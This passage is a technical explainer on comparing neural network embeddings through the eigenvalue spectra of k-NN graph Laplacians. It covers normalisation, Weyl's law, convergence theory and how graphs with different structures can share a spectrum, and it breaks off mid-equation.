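# Comparing neural representations by the eigenvalues of their graph Laplacians

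## From embeddings to a Laplacian spectrum

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, word or sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which its later layers work from. Researchers often want to know whether two networks represent the same things in a similar way. The networks might be two copies of one design trained from different random starting points, or an image model and a text model with no shared training data. Spectral comparison is one family of methods for finding out. It turns each network's embeddings into a graph (a set of points with lines between neighbours), derives a matrix called the graph Laplacian from each graph, and compares the eigenvalues of the two matrices. The sorted eigenvalues summarise a graph's shape, from its broad divisions down to its fine detail. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions, and nobody has to know which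 points correspond, but the eigenvalues do not record which item is at which point in the graph.

### Embeddings and their coordinates

An embedding of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so a set of embeddings is a cloud of points. Training tends to put similar inputs close together, so cats are near other cats and far from cars. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes two image classifiers with comparable accuracy. One represents "fluffy Persian cat" with 512 coordinates, beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91. The other uses 2,048 coordinates, beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. One list cannot be subtracted from the other because their lengths differ, and even if the lengths matched, subtraction would not give a meaningful comparison.

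The loss functions that train embedding models usually depend only on distances or dot products between embeddings (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez et al., 2025, *When Embedding Models Meet*). Rotating the whole set of embeddings about the origin, or reflecting it, leaves the loss unchanged, so the orientation a training run ends in is arbitrary. Maystre and colleagues trained a film recommender on successive six-month windows of ratings, then searched for similar films by comparing a film's vector from a later version with the vectors of the reference version. Without a rotation to align the versions, the search failed to find similar films.

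A figure in Maiorca's thesis shows the same effect for an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trained five separate times on handwritten digits. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud of embeddings spreads most. Fitting it to each of the five clouds separately gives nearly identical plots, with the same clusters in the same arrangement, but fitting it to the first cloud and applying it to the other four gives a jumble. When the architectures also differ, the embeddings can differ in more than orientation. *SEMASIA* (2026), which presents a large dataset of embeddings from many models, adds dimensionality, scale and curvature to the possible differences.

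A fair comparison should ignore rotation and overall scale, but not transformations that stretch some directions and squash others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as items, because a linear map can turn any such representation into any other. Ignoring only rotation and scale preserves the relative distances among the points, and a neighbour graph keeps the short-range part of that pattern.

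### The manifold assumption

Most work on these graphs assumes that real inputs, and a model's embeddings of them, lie on or near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. This is the manifold assumption, and for embeddings the surface is called the representation manifold. For example, a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions, but almost every point in that space is visual noise, and photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as pose or lighting. Distance along the manifold, rather than straight through the surrounding space, is then supposed to track how closely two items are related. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) offer a theory of why this might be so and test its main assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and the activations of language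 models.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* provides some support for the idea. It reports that hidden states with 768 to 2,048 coordinates have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22 in three model families, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) present evidence against the idea in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They counted the neighbours within a given radius of each token (a word or word fragment). On a smooth surface, the logarithm of that count rises linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope gives the dimension. In all four language models they tested, the slope changed abruptly at many tokens, at a significance level of 0.001.

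The two results are not in direct conflict, since Robinson and colleagues tested the table of input vectors, one per token, while the dimension estimates come from hidden states deeper in the network. But the manifold assumption needs checking case by case. The graph can be built from any cloud of points, and the assumption matters only when its eigenvalues are interpreted as estimates of the eigenvalues of a continuous operator on a smooth surface. *A kernel-based analysis of Laplacian Eigenmaps* (Wahl, 2024) proves error bounds for these estimates when the sample is uniform.

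### Building the graph and the matrix

The construction comes from Laplacian eigenmaps, a technique that Belkin and Niyogi introduced in 2001 for representing high-dimensional data in few dimensions. *From Varadhan's Limit to Eigenmaps* (2022) describes its steps. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) gives all the settings for a recent version. Sarkar applied it to a vision model with 768-dimensional embeddings and a language model with 384-dimensional embeddings, using 1,000 captioned photographs. The procedure for each model is as follows.

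1. Choose N items and run each one through the model, which gives N points.
2. Join each point to its k nearest neighbours. Sarkar uses k = 15.
3. Give the edge between points i and j the weight exp(−distance²/σ²), and give every unjoined pair the weight 0. The weights fill an N × N matrix W.
4. Add up each row of W. The sum for item i is its degree, dᵢ. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix, D, with zeros elsewhere.
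5. Form the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
6. Compute the smallest eigenvalues of L and sort them.

Step 2 needs a rule for making the matrix symmetric, because point j can be among the nearest neighbours of i without i being among those of j. The common rule keeps the edge if either point has the other on its list. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) also describes a stricter "mutual" graph, which requires each to be on the other's list. With Sarkar's settings and the common rule, at most 15,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs get an edge, about 3 percent, and the method retains nothing about the cloud beyond those edges.

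The parameter σ in step 3 sets how quickly weight falls with distance. An edge of length σ gets a weight of about 0.37, an edge half as long gets 0.78, and one twice as long gets 0.02. Sarkar sets σ separately for each model, to the mean distance from a point to its k-th neighbour. If every distance in a cloud doubles, σ doubles too, so the weights don't depend on overall scale. Rotating the cloud doesn't change them either, because it changes no distances. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the embedding dimension, so the vision model and the language model both end up with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

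Conventions vary, and different choices can give different graphs, and so different eigenvalues, from the same embeddings. This matters when comparing published numbers. Von Luxburg's weight has 2σ² where Sarkar's has σ². *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) builds the same Laplacian on the internal layers of neural networks but allows the angle between two embeddings as an alternative to straight-line distance.

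The name "Laplacian" also refers to more than one matrix. Von Luxburg warns that authors tend to call whichever one they use "the" graph Laplacian. The unnormalised version is D − W. Its eigenvalues double if every weight doubles, which makes it awkward for comparing two models whose typical weights differ. In the normalised version, the weights are relative to the degrees, so a common factor cancels. Here "Laplacian" means the normalised version unless otherwise stated.

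### Eigenvalues as roughness

An eigenvector of L is a list of N numbers, one per item, that L merely multiplies by a constant, and the constant is the eigenvalue λ. So an eigenvector is a pattern over the items: high on some, low on others. Write f for the eigenvector and let gᵢ = fᵢ/√dᵢ, which corrects each entry for the item's degree. Then

λ = Σ wᵢⱼ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² / Σ dᵢ gᵢ²,

where the top sum runs over the edges and the bottom one over the items. The top measures how much the pattern changes from neighbour to neighbour, with heavy edges counting for more. The bottom measures the overall size of the pattern, so that making all its values larger achieves nothing. An eigenvalue is the roughness of its eigenvector over the graph.

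The smoothest pattern has the same g everywhere, and its eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvector f is then proportional to √dᵢ, although papers often describe it as constant, which is true only if all the degrees are equal. Each later eigenvalue belongs to the smoothest pattern at right angles to all the earlier ones. Huang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Decomposition Framework for Multiscale Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, plot such patterns over a sample of clothing images. The early patterns form broad coherent regions, while the later ones vary from one image to its neighbours. The eigenvalues, in increasing order, therefore run from coarse structure to fine.

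Chung's chapter *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph* proves several facts about the list that follow from the formula. Every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2. The value 2 appears only if some connected piece of the graph can be split into two groups with every edge running between them, so that a pattern can flip sign across every edge. A piece that contains a triangle can't be split this way. If every item has at least one neighbour and no item has an edge to itself, the N eigenvalues add up to N. Their average is then 1, so the spectra of two such graphs of the same size differ only in how the eigenvalues spread around 1.

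The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. For λ to be 0, g must have the same value at both ends of every edge. This makes g constant on each piece, though the constant can differ between pieces. Von Luxburg illustrates this with 200 points drawn from four clusters on a line. Joining each point to its ten nearest neighbours keeps the clusters unconnected, so the first four eigenvalues are 0. If every point is instead joined to every other, with weights that fall off with distance, the graph is a single piece and only the first eigenvalue is 0.

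If the graph is nearly disconnected, the second eigenvalue, λ₂, is small but not zero. Cheeger's inequality quantifies this relationship. Each split of the items into two groups has a ratio, which is the total weight of the edges crossing the split divided by the total degree of whichever group has the smaller total. If φ is the lowest ratio that any split achieves, then λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂), in the form given in University of Washington lecture notes. For example, if λ₂ is 0.02, some split has a ratio of at most 0.2, but its two groups need not be equal in size. A tightly connected group of 20 unusual items with few links to the other 980 can produce a small eigenvalue just as a division down the middle can, so "coarse" structure here means weakly joined groups, which may be small.

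### Four items on a ring

The whole thing can be done by hand for four items. Suppose a model places cat, dog, car and bus at the corners of a rectangle, with cat next to dog and car next to bus along the short sides. Take k = 2. Each item's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners, so the graph is a ring: cat, dog, car, bus and back to cat. Give the short edges, cat–dog and car–bus, the weight 1, and the long edges, dog–car and bus–cat, a smaller weight w. (A common factor cancels, so setting the larger weight to 1 loses nothing.)

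Every item has one short edge and one long edge, so every degree is 1 + w. L has 1 on its diagonal, −1/(1+w) for short edges, −w/(1+w) for long edges, and 0 for items at opposite corners of the rectangle. With w = 0.1, the row for cat is 1, −0.91, 0, −0.09.

Now try the pattern that is +1 on the animals and −1 on the vehicles. Multiplying the cat row by it gives 1 − 0.91 + 0.09 = 0.18, which is 0.18 times cat's own value of 1. The other three rows work out the same way, with a minus sign for the vehicles. So the pattern is an eigenvector and 0.18 is its eigenvalue. Three other patterns complete the set:

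| Pattern (cat, dog, car, bus) | What it separates | Eigenvalue | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | animals from vehicles | 2w/(1+w) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | cat from dog, car from bus | 2/(1+w) | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | every item from both neighbours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The eigenvalue in the second row is small because the pattern changes only across the two weak edges. The third row's pattern changes only across the two strong edges, and its eigenvalue is ten times as large when w is 0.1. The last row's pattern changes across every edge, and its eigenvalue reaches the maximum of 2, which is possible because a ring of four has no triangles.

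The second eigenvalue, λ₂ = 0.18, also describes a random walk that moves from item to item, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. From cat or dog, the next step leads to a vehicle with probability w/(1+w), or 0.09, and the reverse crossing has the same probability. These two probabilities add up to λ₂. Von Luxburg shows that for any connected graph, λ₂ comes from relaxing the problem of finding the split with the lowest such sum. Relaxing the problem cannot raise the minimum, so λ₂ is at most the lowest sum, and on this ring the two are equal.

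As w rises, the two middle eigenvalues move towards each other. The gap between animals and vehicles closes, so the pattern that separates them gets rougher, while the distinction between cat and dog gets relatively smoother. At w = 1 the rectangle becomes a square and the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 2, which agrees with the general formula for rings in Chung's chapter. Because two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their patterns is also an eigenvector, such as +1 on cat, −1 on car and 0 on dog and bus. The animal–vehicle division is then only one of many eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. As w falls to 0, the second eigenvalue also falls to 0 and the ring breaks into two separate pairs.

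The eigenvalues 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2 show how strongly the four items divide into two pairs, but only the eigenvector shows that the pairs are animals and vehicles. A second model could pair the same items differently and have the same eigenvalues.

### Covariance spectra and CKA

In much of the literature on neural networks, "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix other than the graph Laplacian. The spectral metrics in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) use the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measure how much the cloud spreads in each direction. RankMe summarises this spread as an effective number of dimensions, and α-ReQ fits a power law to the decay of the eigenvalues. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) applies both to language models. The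 Gram matrix, which holds the dot products between all pairs of items, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, if the cloud is centred first.

The covariance eigenvalues behave differently from the Laplacian's. For the four items on the rectangle, the covariance matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues, proportional to the squares of the two sides. The animal–vehicle division runs along the long side and gives the larger of these, but it gives the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian. If two well-separated clusters, each with more than k members, move further apart, the leading covariance eigenvalue grows without limit, while the Laplacian spectrum stays the same because no item's neighbours change. Rolling up a flat sheet of points has a similar effect, as long as the layers do not come close enough to become neighbours.

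The usual measure for comparing two models is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used. CKA computes each model's table of similarities between all pairs of items, centres both tables, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which gives a score from 0 to 1. This multiplies each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other, such as the entries for cat and dog, so both models need the same items and we need to know which item in one model corresponds to which in the other.

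Kornblith and colleagues also write linear CKA in terms of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices. Each product of an eigenvalue from one model and an eigenvalue from the other is weighted by the squared dot product of their eigenvectors, which compares the eigenvectors item by item. A distance between two Laplacian spectra uses only the eigenvalues. Reordering the items in one model permutes the rows and columns of its Laplacian but leaves its eigenvalues, and therefore the distance, unchanged.

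## Normalising spectra and reading the distance between them

Turning two eigenvalue lists into one number takes several choices: which Laplacian to use, how many eigenvalues to keep and from which end, whether to rescale them, and how to measure the differences. Sarkar keeps the m smallest non-zero eigenvalues of each model's normalised Laplacian, divides each list by its own largest retained value, and takes the root-mean-square difference:

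δ = √( (1/m) Σ (λᵢ/λₘ − μᵢ/μₘ)² ).

Here λ₁ to λₘ come from one model, μ₁ to μₘ come from the other, and the sum runs from i = 1 to m. The numbering starts after the zero eigenvalue, so λ₁ here is the earlier λ₂. Sarkar sets m to 50.

For the ring of four items, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.18, 1.82 and 2 when the weak edges have weight 0.1, and 0.67, 1.33 and 2 when they have weight 0.5. Dividing by the largest eigenvalue, 2, gives 0.09, 0.91, 1 and 0.33, 0.67, 1, and δ is 0.20. If we keep only the first two eigenvalues and divide by the larger, the lists become 0.1, 1 and 0.5, 1, and δ rises to 0.28. The graphs are the same in both cases, so published distances are comparable only if they use the same m.

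### What the division removes

Dividing by the largest retained eigenvalue removes the overall scale of the list. The lists 0.001, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 are therefore at distance 0, although the first graph nearly falls into four pieces and the second does not. The distance compares only the shape of the curve, such as whether the eigenvalues climb steadily to the last one or rise early and then flatten. In *Tracking Network Dynamics*, a survey of graph distances, Donnat and Holmes (2018) use the term pseudo-distance for a measure like this, which can be zero for two different graphs.

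Dividing by λₘ discards the spectrum's scale, which helps because the right scale for a model's embeddings is unknown. When a graph's points come from a smooth surface, its lowest eigenvalues shrink towards 0 as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods get smaller. Ding and Hu (2025), in *On the edge eigenvalues of sparse random geometric graphs*, review results showing that these eigenvalues have a useful limit only after multiplication by a factor of order 1/r², where r is the radius within which points get an edge. Division cancels this factor, so it doesn't need to be known. However, an error in λₘ rescales the whole list, and the last term of the distance is always 0 because both normalised lists end in 1.

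### Which eigenvalues to keep

Spectral distances usually use the low end of the Laplacian spectrum because it holds the coarse structure. Leaving out the rest can also prevent eigenvalues near 1 from dominating the comparison. Ding and Hu cite a result that, for points spread evenly over a cube, almost all the eigenvalues of the random-walk Laplacian, I − D^(−1)W, approach 1 as the sample grows.

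High dimension makes this worse. *Spectra of sparse high-dimensional random geometric graphs* (Cao and Zhu, 2025) studies graphs made by placing points uniformly on a sphere and joining each pair that is close enough. It proves that if the dimension is high enough relative to the number of neighbours, the overall distribution of the adjacency matrix's eigenvalues approaches that of a random graph whose edges don't depend on position. The extreme eigenvalues can behave differently. *Spectral Concentration and Recovery in Sparse High-Dimensional Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) bounds the leading ones by the larger of two terms, one from random fluctuation and one from the geometry of the sphere, so these eigenvalues can reflect the points' positions when the geometric term is larger. The largest adjacency eigenvalues correspond to the smallest Laplacian ones. Neither paper treats k-NN graphs,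 but together they support keeping the low end of the Laplacian spectrum.

Keeping a fixed number of eigenvalues also makes samples of different sizes comparable. In *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets*, Shnitzer, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) prefer this to deleting or repeating items, which can distort the structure being compared.

A graph's Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the graph. Sarkar computes 51 eigenvalues and drops only the first, so if a graph were in three pieces, two zeros would stay in the list and push every later eigenvalue two places along. Ding and Hu have the same problem with points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, where outlying points form separate pieces. They skip the resulting near-zero eigenvalues before matching the rest to their limits. Anyone comparing two models should at least check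 that their graphs have the same number of pieces.

### Plain and logarithmic differences

Plain differences between eigenvalues give little weight to the coarsest structure. Suppose the first eigenvalue after division is 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for the other. The broadest pattern is twice as rough in the second model, relative to the last retained pattern, but the pair adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared differences, the same amount as a pair at 0.90 and 0.95. Differences of logarithms compare ratios, so 0.05 against 0.10 would count as much as 0.45 against 0.90.

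The effect of taking logarithms of eigenvalues depends on the matrix. Shnitzer and colleagues use a diffusion operator, whose eigenvalues are near 1 for coarse patterns and near 0 for fine ones. The logarithm magnifies differences between the small eigenvalues, where noise tends to dominate, so they limit this effect by adding a small constant and keeping only the largest eigenvalues.

### Which Laplacian

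The normalised and random-walk Laplacians have the same eigenvalues, since one is the other multiplied by D^(1/2) on one side and D^(−1/2) on the other. Only their eigenvectors differ, so a spectral distance is the same whichever we use.

If every item has the same degree, the eigenvalues of the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W, are those of the normalised Laplacian multiplied by that degree. Dividing each spectrum by its largest retained value removes this factor, so after the division the choice between the two Laplacians matters only to the extent that degrees vary. Degrees do vary in a k-NN graph that keeps an edge when either item lists the other among its k nearest neighbours, because every item has at least k neighbours and an item that appears on many lists has more.

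### Weyl's law and intrinsic dimension

The standard interpretation of the curve's shape comes from Weyl's law, which describes the eigenvalues of the Laplace–Beltrami operator. This operator is the continuous counterpart of the graph Laplacian and acts on functions on a smooth surface. Its eigenvalues also measure the roughness of patterns, but there are infinitely many of them. On a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the i-th eigenvalue grows in proportion to i^(2/d) for large i. *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators* (García Trillos, Li and Venkatraman, 2025) uses the law in this form.

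The exponent 2/d comes from counting independent patterns. A pattern with eigenvalue λ varies at a frequency of about √λ, and a d-dimensional space has about (√λ)^d independent patterns up to that frequency. Setting the index i equal to this count, λ^(d/2), and solving for λ gives i^(2/d). The eigenvalues therefore grow linearly with i on a two-dimensional surface but as i^0.2 in ten dimensions, where the 32nd is only twice the first.

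Suppose that two models' eigenvalues follow this law exactly, with dimensions d₁ and d₂. Let a = 2/d₁ and b = 2/d₂. Dividing by the last retained eigenvalue turns the lists into (i/m)^a and (i/m)^b, and the constants of proportionality cancel. For large m the average in the formula for δ becomes an integral:

δ² = ∫₀¹ (xᵃ − xᵇ)² dx = 1/(2a+1) + 1/(2b+1) − 2/(a+b+1) = 2(a−b)² / ((2a+1)(2b+1)(a+b+1)).

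| Dimensions | δ |
|---|---|
| 2 against 10 | 0.37 |
| 5 against 10 | 0.14 |
| 10 against 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 against 13 | 0.04 |
| 20 against 30 | 0.04 |

In this ideal case, δ depends only on the two intrinsic dimensions. It is small between any two manifolds of high dimension, because 2/d changes little once d is large. For example, a manifold of dimension 20 is within 0.13 of every manifold of higher dimension. Sarkar's distance of 0.043 between a vision model and a language model is about what the formula gives for dimensions 10 and 13, or 20 and 30.

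However, fifty eigenvalues are too few for Weyl's law to hold closely in high dimensions. On a ten-dimensional sphere, the first 11 non-zero eigenvalues all equal 10 and the next 65 all equal 22, so the first 50 form two flat steps instead of a smooth curve. A ten-dimensional torus (a cube with opposite faces glued together) also has two steps, but its first step is 20 eigenvalues long. With m = 50, the distance between this sphere and this torus is 0.21, twice the table's value for dimensions 10 and 20, although both shapes have dimension 10. A large δ therefore need not mean that the dimensions differ, because a list of 50 eigenvalues also depends on the particular shape.

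### Convergence of graph Laplacians

Treating a graph's eigenvalues as approximations of a manifold's requires a theorem that they converge to the manifold's eigenvalues. Belkin and Niyogi proved one in the 2000s for graphs that join every pair of points with a Gaussian weight. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019) restate it in *The Shape of Data*. If the Gaussian narrows at a suitable pace as the number of points grows, each eigenvalue converges to the matching eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, and each eigenvector to the matching eigenfunction. The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over the manifold, and it does not give a rate of convergence. *Error estimates for spectral convergence of the graph Laplacian* (2018) gives rates for the unnormalised, normalised and random-walk Laplacians of graphs that join points within a fixed radius.

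Comparisons of neural networks mostly use k-NN graphs, where the neighbourhood radius varies from place to place. Ting, Huang and Jordan (2011), in *An Analysis of the Convergence of Graph Laplacians*, derived the limit of such a graph's Laplacian when the points are unevenly spread. Their result is pointwise, meaning that it applies to the matrix acting on one fixed smooth function, and does not by itself establish how the eigenvalues behave. Calder and García Trillos (2019), in *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on ε-graphs and k-NN graphs*, proved the first convergence rates for the eigenvalues of k-NN graph Laplacians. Their proof is for the unnormalised Laplacian, and they expected a similar analysis to work for the other Laplacians.

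The two papers arrive at the same limit. Write ρ for the density of points on the manifold. Up to a constant, the eigenvalues of the limiting operator are the roughness values

∫ ρ^(1−2/d) |∇f|² / ∫ ρ f²,

where ∇f is the slope of the pattern f. This has the same form as the roughness formula for a graph, but the density appears in both integrals, so the limit is a weighted version of the Laplace–Beltrami operator. Two models can place the same items on the same surface, crowd them together in different regions, and get different spectra. The choice of items matters for the same reason, because a set with many photographs of dogs makes one region dense.

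The effect of the density depends on the dimension. For d = 2 the exponent 1 − 2/d is 0, and a given slope counts equally in crowded and empty regions. For d = 20 the exponent is 0.9, and the same slope counts almost in proportion to the number of points in the region. For a k-NN graph, the long-run growth of the eigenvalues depends on the dimension alone, because ρ enters Weyl's law for this operator through the integral of (ρ/ρ^(1−2/d))^(d/2), which simplifies to the integral of ρ and is always 1. The density still affects the early eigenvalues and their departures from Weyl's curve.

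Ting and colleagues showed the effect on a curved two-dimensional surface with few points near its edges. Laplacian eigenmaps built from the plain k-NN graph badly distorted the surface. When they multiplied each edge's weight by the geometric mean of the estimated densities at its two ends, most of the distortion disappeared. This reweighting gives the graph the same limit as one with ordinary Gaussian weights. Shnitzer and colleagues instead correct for density by dividing each weight by the row sums of the two items it connects before they normalise the matrix.

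The bandwidth σ also affects the limit. Ting and colleagues found that "self-tuning" weights, which scale each distance by the k-th-neighbour distances of the two points involved, lead to the same limit as an unweighted k-NN graph. Sarkar's graph adapts to the local density when drawing edges but uses one σ for the whole cloud, so every edge is weak in a sparse region, where all the neighbours are far away. Neither of the two k-NN results covers this combination when the density is uneven.

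### How far 1,000 items are from the limit

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of items N grows and each neighbourhood shrinks. The neighbourhoods shrink very slowly when the dimension d is high. A region that holds a fraction k/N of the points has a radius of about (k/N)^(1/d) relative to the size of the whole cloud, and Calder and García Trillos's error bound for eigenvalues is proportional to this radius. The second column of the table gives the radius for Sarkar's settings, k = 15 and N = 1,000.

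| Intrinsic dimension d | Relative neighbourhood radius, (15/1,000)^(1/d) | Growth in N needed to halve an error of order N^(−2/(d+4)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.43 | 23 times |
| 10 | 0.66 | 128 times |
| 20 | 0.81 | 4,096 times |

The 15 nearest neighbours form a local patch in two dimensions, but in 20 dimensions they reach about four-fifths of the way across the cloud, so an edge gives little information about local geometry. With k still at 15, a ten-dimensional cloud would need about 20 billion items to have neighbourhoods as small as those of 1,000 items in two dimensions. Language models' hidden states have an estimated 15 to 22 dimensions, which puts these models near the bottom of the table.

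If the number of neighbours, k, is too large, edges span too much of the surface, and if it is too small, the graph is irregular and may break up. Calder and García Trillos's proof that the eigenvalues converge requires k to be much larger than log N and much smaller than N. Their best rate requires k to be at least a constant times N^(4/(d+4)) (log N)^(d/(d+4)). *Graph Laplacians on Shared Nearest Neighbor graphs* (2023) requires k to be much larger than the same expression in a pointwise result for a related graph. For 1,000 items, the expression is about 190 in two dimensions and about 20 in fifteen. k = 15 is below both values, although the constant is unknown.

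Tsitsulin and colleagues use k = 5. They cite a theorem that random k-NN graphs are connected once k is above about 0.51 log N, and report that k = 5 gave connected graphs at every sample size they tried. A connected graph has no extra zeros in its spectrum, but convergence requires a larger k. For 1,000 items, log N is 6.9, which is already more than 5.

Calder and García Trillos later improved the error bound to order N^(−1/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. In 2025, García Trillos and colleagues improved it to N^(−2/(d+4)) for graphs with a fixed radius, which is the rate used in the last column of the table. They also proved that no method using the same samples can estimate an eigenvalue and its eigenfunction together at a faster rate when the error includes the eigenfunction's slope. *Improved convergence rate of kNN graph Laplacians* (2024) gives the same rate as the expected rate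 for the eigenvalues of self-tuned k-NN graphs, but proves only a slower pointwise rate.

Eigenvalues alone may be easier to estimate. *Minimax spectral estimation of weighted Laplace operators* (Chaubet and Divol, 2025) proved that if the manifold is known and only the density must be estimated, the error in the eigenvalues can fall as fast as N^(−8/(8+d)) under comparable smoothness assumptions, or as N^(−1/2) in dimensions below 8. For d = 15 and N = 1,000, N^(−8/(8+d)) is 0.09 and N^(−2/(d+4)) is 0.48, though each is multiplied by an unknown constant. The method corrects the bias of a density estimate on the known manifold. The manifold underlying embeddings is unknown, so the faster rate is not available to someone who has only a k-NN graph.

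The spectrum of a 1,000-item graph is an exact property of that graph, and two graphs built in the same way from the same items can be compared as graphs. But the theorems do not justify treating the 50 retained eigenvalues as measurements of an underlying surface. Sarkar acknowledges that estimation error affects the distance and suggests repeating the comparison with more items and other graph constructions. If δ changed substantially with N or k, it would be hard to attribute its value to the models.

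### What the construction fixes in advance

Two normalised spectra will agree to some extent whatever the data, because the normalised eigenvalues of any graph without self-loops or isolated items average 1, as noted earlier.

The spread of the eigenvalues is also constrained, because the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The N diagonal entries are all 1 and contribute N, and each off-diagonal entry contributes wᵢⱼ²/(DᵢDⱼ), where Dᵢ is the degree of item i. In an unweighted graph where every item has exactly k neighbours, each row has k nonzero off-diagonal entries, which contribute 1/k² each and 1/k in total. The mean square of the eigenvalues is therefore 1 + 1/k. Since their mean is 1, their standard deviation is 1/√k, or 0.26 when k = 15. The mean and standard deviation would be the same for photographs, sentences and random noise.

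The ring of four items fits the formula. With equal weights its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2, whose mean square is 1.5, or 1 + 1/2. When the long edges have weight 0.1, the mean square rises to 1.83, because each item then has in effect little more than one neighbour. A narrow bandwidth also spreads out the eigenvalues of a larger graph, because the closest neighbours then have most of the weight. Real k-NN graphs meet the formula's conditions only roughly, since their degrees and weights vary, but two graphs built with the same k and the same rule for σ tend to have similar spreads.

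This matters most for methods that use the whole spectrum. The heat trace, which Tsitsulin and colleagues compare, is the sum of exp(−tλ) over all the eigenvalues. Its expansion in powers of t begins N − Nt + (t²/2) Σλ². In unweighted k-regular graphs of equal size, these three terms are the same for every dataset, so the heat traces are nearly equal at small t regardless of the data.

The mean and mean square constrain the lowest eigenvalues much less. Suppose 1,000 items form 50 separate groups of 20, and each item has an edge to 15 others in its own group. The graph is 15-regular, so its eigenvalues have mean 1 and mean square 1 + 1/15, yet the lowest 50 are all 0. A random 15-regular graph has the same mean and mean square, but apart from a single zero its eigenvalues typically start at about 0.5. The fixed mean and mean square therefore cannot explain a close match between the lowest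 50 eigenvalues of two models. Sarkar suggests that part of the similarity may come from properties the two k-NN graphs share by construction. Testing this would require repeating the calculation on graphs built from unrelated or randomised embeddings.

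## Different structures with the same spectrum

Suppose a second model arranges the four items on the ring in the order cat, car, dog, bus. Its strong links (weight 1) are cat–car and dog–bus, and its weak links (weight 0.1) are car–dog and bus–cat. The first model's strong links were cat–dog and car–bus, so the two models share no strong links. But both have the eigenvalues 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2, so every spectral distance between them is 0.

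The two models have the same eigenvalues and differ only in their eigenvectors. In the first model, the animal–vehicle pattern is the broadest division, with an eigenvalue of 0.18. In the second, it is the roughest pattern, changing across every link, with an eigenvalue of 2. CKA gives these two models a low score. If each model's rectangle is twice as long as it is wide, their linear CKA is 1/17, or about 0.06.

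### Relabelling

Swapping the labels "dog" and "car" turns the first graph into the second. Relabelling a graph changes its Laplacian L to PLPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If Lf = λf, then PLPᵀ(Pf) = PLf = λ(Pf), because PᵀP = I. The eigenvector's entries move to the new labels and its eigenvalue stays the same, so relabelling a graph never changes its spectrum.

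A set of 1,000 items can be relabelled in 1,000! ways, or about 4 × 10^2567. If the graph has no symmetry, each relabelling gives a different arrangement of the items, and all the arrangements have the same spectrum.

For some purposes this is an advantage. Tsitsulin, Mottin and colleagues (2018), in *NetLSD*, require it of any good graph comparison, because they want to compare graphs such as chemical compounds and social networks, whose nodes have no natural matching. But when two models represent the same items, the question is usually whether they group the same items together.

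### Graphs that no relabelling can match

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one gives the other, but graphs can have the same spectrum without being isomorphic. As Sason, Krupnik and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Spectral Graph Determination*, two graphs have the same spectrum if their matrices L₁ and L₂ are similar, which for symmetric matrices means L₂ = QL₁Qᵀ for some orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection). The graphs are isomorphic only if Q can be a permutation matrix. Other orthogonal matrices mix the values of several items instead of moving each value to a new place.

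The smallest example for the normalised Laplacian is a pair of graphs with four items each, the ring with equal weights and a star in which one central item is joined to three others that have no links among themselves. Both have the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, although the ring has four edges and the star has three. Their unnormalised Laplacians have different eigenvalues, 0, 2, 2 and 4 for the ring and 0, 1, 1 and 4 for the star.

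The normalised Laplacian misses the difference because it works with averages. Its eigenvector equation, in terms of the degree-corrected values gᵢ, is

(average of g over the neighbours of i) = (1 − λ) gᵢ,

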